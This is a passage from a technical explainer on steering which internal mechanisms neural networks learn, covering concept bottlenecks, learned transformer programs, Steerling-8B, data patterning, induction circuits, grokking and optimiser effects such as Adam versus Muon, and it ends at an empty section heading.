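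Rounding every score to yes or no blocks this route, but it also discards information that may be useful, especially if the list of concepts is incomplete. Many designs therefore let more information through. Concept embedding models give each concept a whole vector instead of one number, and hybrid models add a side channel that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for leakage. Gao and colleagues counter this in CB-LLM, a hybrid language model, by using adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel, much as some fairness methods remove protected attributes.

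*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage, the extra information the concepts carried about the answer, in four designs using one random seed. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, the embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. The fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful only with a separate check that the answer depends on the concepts.

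### Transformers that become Python programs

A designer can also prescribe the kinds of operation a network may use and have it learn the program through training. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that it could be converted into equivalent Python code. The residual stream holds separate named variables, and every component writes its output to a new one. An attention head reads one variable as its query and another as its key, and a learned table determines which values match. The head then copies a value from a single matching position, or counts the matches. Each MLP acts as a lookup table.

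Gradient descent cannot adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so training begins with mixtures. If two candidate variables have learned scores of 2 and 1, a softmax at temperature $\tau$ gives the first a share of

$$\frac{e^{2/\tau}}{e^{2/\tau} + e^{1/\tau}}.$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$ the share is 73 per cent, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is 99.995 per cent. Training adds random noise to the scores and gradually lowers the temperature until each choice is effectively discrete.

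On five of seven small algorithmic tasks, the best programs were more than 99 per cent accurate. Ordinary transformers still did better on most tasks, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks on which it failed. The programs were also less tidy than human ones. One that sorted up to eight symbols was about 300 lines long, and one of its heads looked for a 1 or a 4.

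In an October 2026 audit, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke found that these accuracy figures hid many failures. When they counted an answer as right only if every symbol in it was right, accuracy fell from 83 to 16 per cent on a task that ranks symbols by frequency, and from 75 to 3 per cent on addition. Converting a model to discrete choices could also greatly reduce accuracy. One partly trained addition model got 90.5 per cent of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it got 14.2 per cent.

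The audit also showed that readable code can help explain an error. One program, which had to count how often each symbol appeared, made no errors on its test sample, but a formal verifier found that it answered "six" for a string of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had seven as an answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

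The frequency-ranking program was harder to fix. Its code counted the 4s in one input correctly, but under the final weights that count favored outputting 4 twice. The researchers could read each line, but they could explain only particular answers and did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

### A language model built around named concepts

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, applies the bottleneck idea on a much larger scale. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first inherently interpretable language model. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June 2026.

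Just before the output, the model splits its hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three terms. To get labels, Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts and trained a classifier to label the whole training corpus.

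The sum is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so the equation would hold even if the concepts were meaningless. Guide Labs acknowledges this risk and penalises or randomly drops the remainder during training. It doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model, and ordinary opaque transformer layers compute the concept scores.

Measurements give a better idea of how well the design works:

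- The concepts supplied 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to the output. This figure combines named and unlabelled concepts, so it does not show how much of a prediction depends on the named ones.
- People rated how well the concept labels fitted lists of associated words. The labels scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people, but this part of the study covered only 34 concepts. It tested the names, not whether the model's concept units carry additional information.
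- Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3). Guide Labs says that the rival models used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

The benchmark comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with differences in data and training. Guide Labs therefore also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. But the largest of these models used about 250 times less compute than Steerling-8B, so the conclusion is an extrapolation at full size. Guide Labs released the model without its training code, which makes the result harder for others to check.

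### How much the designer has to know

All these methods require the designer to know at least part of the right structure. Nobody can write a causal model for composing an essay, for example. A network trained to follow a mistaken model may bypass that model or lose accuracy. A designer who knows the whole algorithm may not need a neural network.

But a partial specification can be enough. In the pointer task, Geiger and colleagues prescribed only the rule for following the pointer and let the network learn to read handwriting, which is hard to program. For BERT, they prescribed a single intermediate variable. Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts serve a similar purpose. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some of them came to represent British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages, although nobody had specified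 these.

The unspecified part of the network may do most of the computation, as can happen when a bottleneck has a side channel. The best way to check for this is to intervene on the specified part, and Steerling-8B's first results on this test were disappointing. After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its activations. About a third of the concepts tested never became active, no matter how strongly Guide Labs steered. On a combined score for expressing the concept and writing well, steering got 1.02 out of 2, while naming the concept in the prompt got 1.16. Giving a concept its own place in the network had not been enough to make the model respond to it reliably. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to such interventions, and the steering score rose to 1.15.

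## Growing or suppressing a chosen circuit during training

Prescribing a structure requires a designer to say where in the network each variable or concept belongs. A developer can instead leave the network's design alone and change how much it learns from each example, or penalise an internal pattern for part of training. Either change can make a circuit form earlier, later or not at all. Choosing which examples to emphasise is hard, because a developer can rarely tell from reading an example how it will affect the network's circuits.

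### Working backwards from structure to data

Wang and Murfet call their method patterning. They measure how a network's internal quantities respond to small changes in the data mix, then work backwards from a desired internal change to the data that should produce it. The measurement gives

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh.$$

Here $dh$ lists small changes in the emphasis on each training example (how much its loss counts), and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the internal quantities. Each entry $\chi_{ik}$ of the susceptibility matrix $\chi$ is the change in quantity $i$ per unit of extra emphasis on example $k$. Each quantity is an average over a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights that gives higher probability to settings that fit the data.

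To find the right data, the developer reverses the equation:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $d\mu_{\text{target}}$ is the desired internal change and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$. There are usually far more examples than internal quantities, so many changes to the data would reach the target. The pseudoinverse picks the smallest.

Suppose there are two quantities and two examples, and the rows of $\chi$ are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Each example affects one quantity, and the first has twice as strong an effect. To lower the first quantity by 1 and raise the second by 1, the developer changes the emphasis by (−0.5, +1):

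$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ +1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ +1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the data contained two copies of the second example, the smallest solution would raise the emphasis on each copy by 0.5. If a row contained only zeros, no change of emphasis could affect that row's quantity. A row of tiny numbers would require a huge change, but the equation holds only for small changes.

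Measuring $\chi$ doesn't require retraining. Wang and Murfet start from a trained network and take many small, noisy gradient steps around it, which gives a sample of nearby weight settings. Up to a constant factor,

$$\chi_{ik} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_i(w),\; \ell_k(w) - L(w)\big),$$

where $\phi_i(w)$ is the internal quantity at weights $w$, $\ell_k(w)$ is the loss on example $k$ and $L(w)$ is the average loss. Suppose the weight settings that raise $\phi_i$ also raise the loss on example $k$ by more than the average. Emphasising that example then makes those settings less probable, so the average of $\phi_i$ falls. This is why the formula has a minus sign.

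### Making one bracket rule harder to learn

Wang and Murfet used patterning to choose between the Nested and Equal-Count rules, which both fit the training strings. The internal quantities they used were the local learning coefficients $\lambda$ of the two solutions. A solution has a higher $\lambda$ when it constrains the weights more tightly.

If a network has only two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, both weights must stay near zero to keep the loss low. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc, and halving $\epsilon$ halves its area, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ then form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

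At equal loss, the posterior gives more weight to the solution with lower $\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ for the unwanted solution should steer training away from it. This works only if gradient descent also favours lower $\lambda$ at equal loss, and Wang and Murfet count their own experiments as further evidence that it does. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses a more local version of the idea, treating the weights around each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model. That is enough to give susceptibilities a meaning at a single checkpoint, but predicting which of two distant solutions training will reach still requires the stronger assumption about gradient descent.

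To find useful strings, Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of the bracket networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count and looked for strings that affected $\lambda$ very differently in the two groups. Two kinds stood out:

- Almost-nested strings, such as `(())))`, would be correctly nested without their last two brackets. Emphasising them should raise $\lambda$ for Nested.
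- Almost-equal strings, such as `)())`, have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their paths mostly stay below the starting height. Emphasising them should raise $\lambda$ for Equal-Count.

Both rules answer False to all of these strings, so adding more of them keeps the training data consistent with both rules. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each kind, replaced other False strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset, one for each combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders. The last column of the table gives the mean accuracy on the separating strings, where 1 means that a network always follows Nested and 0 means that it always follows Equal-Count.

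| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on $\lambda$ | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Raise $\lambda$ for Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Raise $\lambda$ for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much further for Nested | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. A developer choosing data by eye might have expected these near misses to teach the network to check nesting carefully instead.

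The almost-equal strings were meant to shift the networks towards Nested by making Equal-Count harder. They made Nested easier instead, but the networks still shifted towards it because $\lambda$ fell further for Nested than for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the dataset was too large for their equation, which assumes small changes. They had added four copies each of 19,000 strings, which made up more than a third of the new dataset. The result supports the idea that $\lambda$ influences which rule a network learns, but also shows that the equation can mispredict how $\lambda$ will respond.

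The experiment did not test an equally large but arbitrary change to the dataset. However, such a change would be unlikely to push the networks in opposite directions, with each effect in the intended direction.

### Growing an induction circuit

Wang and Murfet also controlled a circuit in a language model. An induction circuit continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. As Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) explain in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the circuit needs heads in two layers:

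1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. At "Lovelace" it records "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose recorded token matches the current one. It finds "Lovelace" and copies it, which makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word.

Researchers detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives, from each token in the copy, to the token that came right after the same token in the original.

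Wang and Murfet's model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They measured how each of the 16 heads responded to each training token, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting matrix. Earlier work had linked the second-strongest pattern to the induction circuit. The tokens at one end of this pattern complete repeated sequences, as in the later appearances of a rare biological term. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting.

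With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

The intervention had some side effects. With a multiplier of 0, the heads also responded differently to word parts, numbers and opening delimiters. The unmodified model had the lowest loss on ordinary text, so even strengthening the circuit made the model slightly worse overall.

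A developer might instead try to block the heads that do the copying, but other heads can take over. Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires an induction circuit. They used clamping, which fixes chosen activations throughout training, to leave only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Whichever head they left active, the network still learned the task almost perfectly, but it took longer. If copying still lowers the training loss, blocking a few heads may only delay the circuit.

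### What decides whether and when the circuit forms

Induction heads tend to appear suddenly, and Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when. If $B$ is the number of text passages in each batch and $C$ is the length of a passage in tokens, the heads appear after about

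$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

training steps. With passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 1,300 for a batch of 128. The larger batch gets there in fewer steps but needs more text, about 170 million tokens instead of 46 million. Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters and checked the formula against existing ones of up to 7 billion. Predicted and observed amounts of text had a correlation of 0.986.

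The formula predicts when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled frequency, which is how often a token repeats so that the model can copy what followed it before, and reliability, which is how often copying gives the right answer. When tokens repeated at a tenth of positions, induction heads formed if copying was right at least 30 per cent of the time. When copying was right only 10 per cent of the time, they never formed, however often tokens repeated.

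This helps to explain why a small change to the data may only shift the timing. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training passage contributed to a particular head. They used an influence function,

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the head's own weights, $L(z)$ for the loss on passage $z$, $f$ for a measure of how well the head does its job, and $H$ for the curvature of the loss. Like a susceptibility, it estimates the effect of emphasising an example without retraining, but it uses the slope and curvature at one point instead of a sample of nearby weights.

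The researchers then tested the estimates by retraining models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Deleting the most influential passages, at most a tenth of the total, delayed induction heads or weakened them for a time. Duplicating those passages sped up the heads' development, while random deletions and duplications had almost no effect. The models' scores eventually converged, however, and the heads kept developing when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the passages during the critical period. Ordinary text contains so much repetition that removing a tenth of it leaves plenty to learn from. Wang and Murfet's strictest setting, by contrast, removed the clearest cases throughout training.

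The influential passages were often repetitive code, LaTeX or XML, and some were meaningless strings of repeated characters. A language model turned these patterns into programs that generate synthetic training text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the training period studied, with no measurable loss in general language modelling or factual recall. Patterns from the smallest model also worked in the largest, and they worked better there than the largest model's own patterns. A developer could therefore use a small model to search for useful data with less compute, at least for this circuit.

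### Suppressing a readable pattern for a few thousand steps

All these interventions change the data, but a developer can also act on a mechanism directly, using a penalty that can be turned on and off. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) applied such a penalty to BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. During normal training, some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This structure appears abruptly after about 20,000 steps, when the loss also drops sharply. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

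To test whether the structure caused the improvement, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\alpha$ suppresses the structure, and a negative $\alpha$ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses the acceptable sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

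| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Word-prediction loss | Language tasks after fine-tuning | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Permanent suppression hurt grammar, which is evidence that the structure helps the model with grammar. Observing finished models would not have shown this, because the strength of the structure did not correlate with ability across ordinary runs with different random seeds. The suppressed model still scored 0.67, well above chance, so it had other ways to handle some grammar. The penalty also stopped heads from attending strongly to those words for any other purpose, which may account for part of the damage.

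Promoting this easily interpreted attention structure did not improve grammar and made the model much worse at predicting words. Developers therefore can't assume that rewarding readable attention will produce a better model, or even one that is better at the job the attention seems to do.

The suppressed models revealed a competing mechanism. Their loss dropped suddenly at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to use words from the whole passage with less regard to their position. Lifting the penalty at 3,000 steps let the model benefit from this strategy and then also acquire the grammatical structure, sooner and more strongly than usual. After longer suppression, the usual jump in grammatical attention never came. Lifting the penalty during the 6,000-step transition produced poorer models than lifting it before or after.

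The gain from early suppression was small. The researchers suppressed the circuit for 3,000 steps because that gave the best loss of the durations they tried, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The stronger result is that the same penalty either helped or did lasting damage, depending on when it ended.

### Mechanisms that share parts

Competing mechanisms can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), small transformers received two labelled pictures of handwritten characters and had to label a third, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. A network could copy the matching picture's label, or it could memorise which label belongs to which character and pick that label from the two given. The networks learned to copy, but with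 further training they switched to the memorised labels.

Copying and remembering labels used the same second layer. The networks switched from copying to remembering in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. Copying could not emerge quickly unless remembering was developing at the same time, so suppressing remembering from the start to protect copying might have delayed copying too. Changing the data worked better. When the third picture was identical to one of the first two, instead of a different drawing of the same character, remembering lost its long-run advantage and the networks kept copying.

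The order in which a network learns features can also affect how prominent they are in its activations without changing what it computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks reported both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. A plot of the two main directions of variation barely showed the hard feature. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A feature that becomes more prominent after a change in training may just have been learned earlier, so researchers also need to check whether the network uses it differently.

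### Removing copying from billion-parameter models

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters and ignored its loss wherever an induction circuit could have supplied the answer. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the passage, they ignored the loss on "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". This excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They didn't need susceptibilities, because they already knew what the circuit does.

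After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the altered model. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5 per cent, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, as did one in the altered model.

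Removing the reward for copying also rewarded the model for not copying, because in the tokens that still counted towards the loss, a repeated word was never followed by the same token as before. The altered model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. These six heads still attended to the earlier occurrence but used it to suppress copying, which attention patterns alone would not have shown.

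After 5,000 steps, the altered model was much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the control. Real documents often repeat names and phrases, so a model that avoids repeating them predicts such text badly.

The altered model kept some related abilities. Researchers had suspected that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general, including tasks whose answer is not in the text. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Across 34 tasks of this kind, the altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary one 20.6 per cent. When the right answer never appeared among the worked examples, the altered model scored higher, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1 per cent.

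This result complicates a finding from *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Chen and colleagues reported that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and took this as evidence of a causal link. But they measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was late in a passage than near its beginning, and Şahin and colleagues found that a very similar measure mostly reflects copying. The two studies are compatible if induction heads drive copying but not the more abstract kind of learning.

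Şahin and colleagues found similar trends in a 2.8-billion-parameter model and in two further runs with different seeds. This evidence is broader than that of most circuit studies, which examine a single model and often a single checkpoint, as Biderman and colleagues point out. It shows that developers can suppress a known circuit in a moderately sized language model if they can write a rule that identifies the training data that reward it. The data-attribution method also ran on models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, but nobody retrained those models to test whether the passages it identified had the predicted effect.

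Choosing between two complete algorithms that fit the data equally well is harder, and the evidence that it can be done still comes from the small bracket networks. Patterning is meant for such cases, where no one can tell by reading the data which examples favour which mechanism. At present it takes a lot of computing. The measurements for the 3-million-parameter language model took about 500 times as much as training it. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computing needed to measure one checkpoint grows in proportion to model size, while the computing needed to train a model on the ideal amount of data grows with the square of its size. To reduce the computing further, they suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or adjusting the data only during the short periods when a structure forms.

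## Optimisers, weight decay and learning rates

Patterning changes the data to favour one of two solutions that fit equally well. Changing the optimiser can have the same effect with the data and architecture fixed. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and must make $2w_1 + w_2$ equal 5. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so $w_1$ moves twice as fast as $w_2$ and training ends at (2, 1). Adam, long the default optimiser for deep networks, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. In a simplified version, both weights take equal steps and training ends at (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions have zero loss, but on a new input that uses only $w_1$, the first outputs 2 and the second 1.67.

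### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Grokking is a delayed switch from memorising to generalising. A network trained on some of the sums in modular addition soon gets all of those sums right but fails on the rest. If training continues for long enough, it abruptly starts to get the rest right too. The network already fitted the training data before the switch, so something other than that fit must favour the new solution.

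*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to competition between a circuit that memorises examples and one that generalises. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in right answers, so minimising it enlarges the weights, while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit's efficiency is the strength of its output for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

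Suppose either circuit can give the right answer a score of 12, but the memorising circuit needs a norm of 4 and the generalising circuit a norm of 3. Their efficiencies are then $12/4 = 3$ and $12/3 = 4$. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}P^2$ to the loss, where $P$ is the norm and $\alpha$ the strength of the decay, so the memorising circuit adds $8\alpha$ and the generalising circuit $4.5\alpha$. The network can keep the same answers and lower its total loss by relying more on the generalising circuit.

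The switch to the generalising circuit comes late because that circuit, though more efficient, is slower to learn. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues made both circuits equally fast to learn, and the delay disappeared. When they made the generalising circuit the less efficient one, it never grew.

The theory also predicts an effect of dataset size. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows, while a circuit that really adds needs no change. Below some critical size, memorising should be the more efficient option. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 113:

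- Memorising should need a larger norm as the dataset grows. They isolated memorisation by training on random labels, which have no pattern to learn, and found that it did. For generalising circuits, dataset size made no difference.
- A network that has already generalised should return to memorising if it trains further on a small enough part of the data. It did. Test accuracy fell from perfect to near zero, with a sharp change around the critical size.
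- The strength of weight decay should not affect how far accuracy falls. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs finished with middling accuracy after a delay. One of the networks reached 83 per cent.

The return to memorisation is the most striking result, because the researchers only removed examples, and the remaining ones all fitted the rule the network had learned. But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since grokking sometimes occurs without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also tends to produce efficient circuits. They doubt that circuits compete so cleanly in larger models, because a language model needs many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned.

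In practice, the settings still determine which solution a training run reaches. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 7,560 networks on the same 368 sums modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths. The table gives an example of each outcome.

| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the training sums only | 0.87 | 0.00003 |
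| Generalised after a delay | 2.36 | 0.00012 |
| Fitted the training sums, then lost them | 1.43 | 0.00125 |
| Never fitted the training sums | 28.7 | 0.00019 |

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes a threshold of weight decay below which the structure that performs modular addition does not form. This is hard to reconcile with the third prediction, unless weak decay only makes the switch too slow to observe.

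Weight decay favours the circuit that needs the smallest weights, which may not be the one a developer wants. If the number of layers affects which bracket rule needs smaller weights, that would explain why weight decay favoured different rules in different transformers.

### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

The learning rule can also change how many neurons carry out an algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31. Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same algorithm, which represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. But the size of the circuit varied. They measured it by the effective number of neurons,

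$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the norm of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. If two neurons have norm 1 and two have norm 0, the effective number is 2.

A layer of 256 neurons trained with Adam had an effective number of about 154. Sager and colleagues trace this to adding weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescaled the sum. For a neuron with a tiny gradient, the decay made up most of the sum, and Adam scaled it up into a full-sized step towards zero. When they gave every neuron in the layer a gradient of the same length, without changing its direction, the effective number rose to 254, but test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. Of eight alternative optimisers, only Nero, which rescales each neuron separately, spread the computation across the layer in this way.

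The spread-out circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted random neurons, but the concentrated ones withstood more pruning and adapted about twice as fast to subtraction, largely by using previously unused neurons. Sager and colleagues did not test which kind people find easier to understand. They did find that the circuit extracted by pruning could vary several-fold in size for the same algorithm, so comparing circuit sizes can mislead if the networks were trained with different learning rules.

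### Designing an optimiser for a property

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too narrowly, by how fast they reduce the loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the optimiser's path determines which one it reaches. If there were only one, every successful optimiser would end there and speed would be the main difference. The architecture limits what a network can represent, and the optimiser further limits what it can learn in practice. Pascanu and colleagues therefore want researchers to design optimisers for the properties they need in the trained network, even if training becomes slower.

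Their first example concerns forgetting. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of the MNIST digits, one after another, and compared optimisers. Adam rescales each weight separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for how changes to different weights interact. Networks trained with Shampoo retained more of their performance on the earlier versions than those trained with Adam's variant AdamW or with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples. Their activations also had a lower effective rank, meaning that they were concentrated in fewer directions. This fits the idea that compact representations interfere less with each other, but the experiment did not establish that the lower rank reduced forgetting.

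The second example is an optimiser that favours sparse weights. It multiplies each step by a power of the weight's current size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,|w_i|^{\beta} g_i, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1, so small weights tend to stay small, and a developer can delete many of them afterwards with little damage. Pascanu and colleagues derived this rule from an existing method, Power-propagation, which produces a similar effect by changing how the network represents its weights. They rely on that method's results and present their own examples as closer to thought experiments than to finished methods.

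The connection with Power-propagation also supports an objection that Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge: changing the optimiser may be unnecessary if changing the model can do the same job. They reply that one route may be easier than the other, and that a developer who fine-tunes a large existing model often cannot change its architecture. Another objection is that preferences should not be built in by hand when a network could learn what it needs from data. But every optimiser already favours some solutions over others, so avoiding a deliberate choice leaves those existing preferences in place.

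### Learning features together or one at a time

Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for training language models, has an unusually clear preference. It treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and splits it into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. It then sets all the nonzero strengths to 1:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{step} = -\eta\, UV^\top.$$

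If two directions in the gradient have strengths 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first, while Muon moves equally far along both. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones, but Muon learns them together.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that this can hurt generalisation. They trained two-layer transformers to count around a ring of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested steps of −2. The SGD model did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, but the Muon model did poorly. One attention head contributed much more than the other in the SGD model, while the Muon model's heads contributed more equally. The researchers suggest that learning all the heads at once led Muon to treat related steps as separate tasks.

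In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the two clues later disagreed, the SGD model relied more on the digit and the Muon model more on the pixel. But as the researchers made the pixel brighter during training, the advantage shifted from SGD to Muon. SGD concentrates on the strongest feature, which helps only if that feature is the right one. This may also explain why *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for Adam, which learned more varied features than SGD and generalised better on several datasets with misleading correlations.

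Muon's preference also depends on the batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the noise in small batches can make Muon learn strong features first again. Suppose two directions have gradients of 2 and 1, and a batch adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. Muon keeps only the sign of each noisy gradient, and the noise often reverses it. The average steps shrink to about 0.16 and 0.08 of a full step, so Muon again learns the stronger feature twice as fast.

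Their evidence from large networks is weaker than the theory. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the model's total effective rank by only 0.6 per cent. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained on batches in some of their experiments, and Muon, or a simplified version of it, still generalised badly.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and language models of up to 354 million parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser. The Muon models had the best average results on blurred or noisy images and on text with typing errors. In most layers, probes trained on the Muon models' activations also separated the right answer from its closest rival by a wider margin. In an image transformer, the average effective rank was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with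 SGD and 1.9 with Adam.

These researchers disagree about whether a high rank is good. Ruan and colleagues take it as a sign of rich features that transfer well to new tasks, while Pascanu and colleagues associate a low rank with less forgetting. Dragutinović and colleagues found a high rank in a network that had memorised its training cases. A developer therefore can't use rank alone to judge whether an optimiser has produced a better mechanism.

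### Flat basins and large steps

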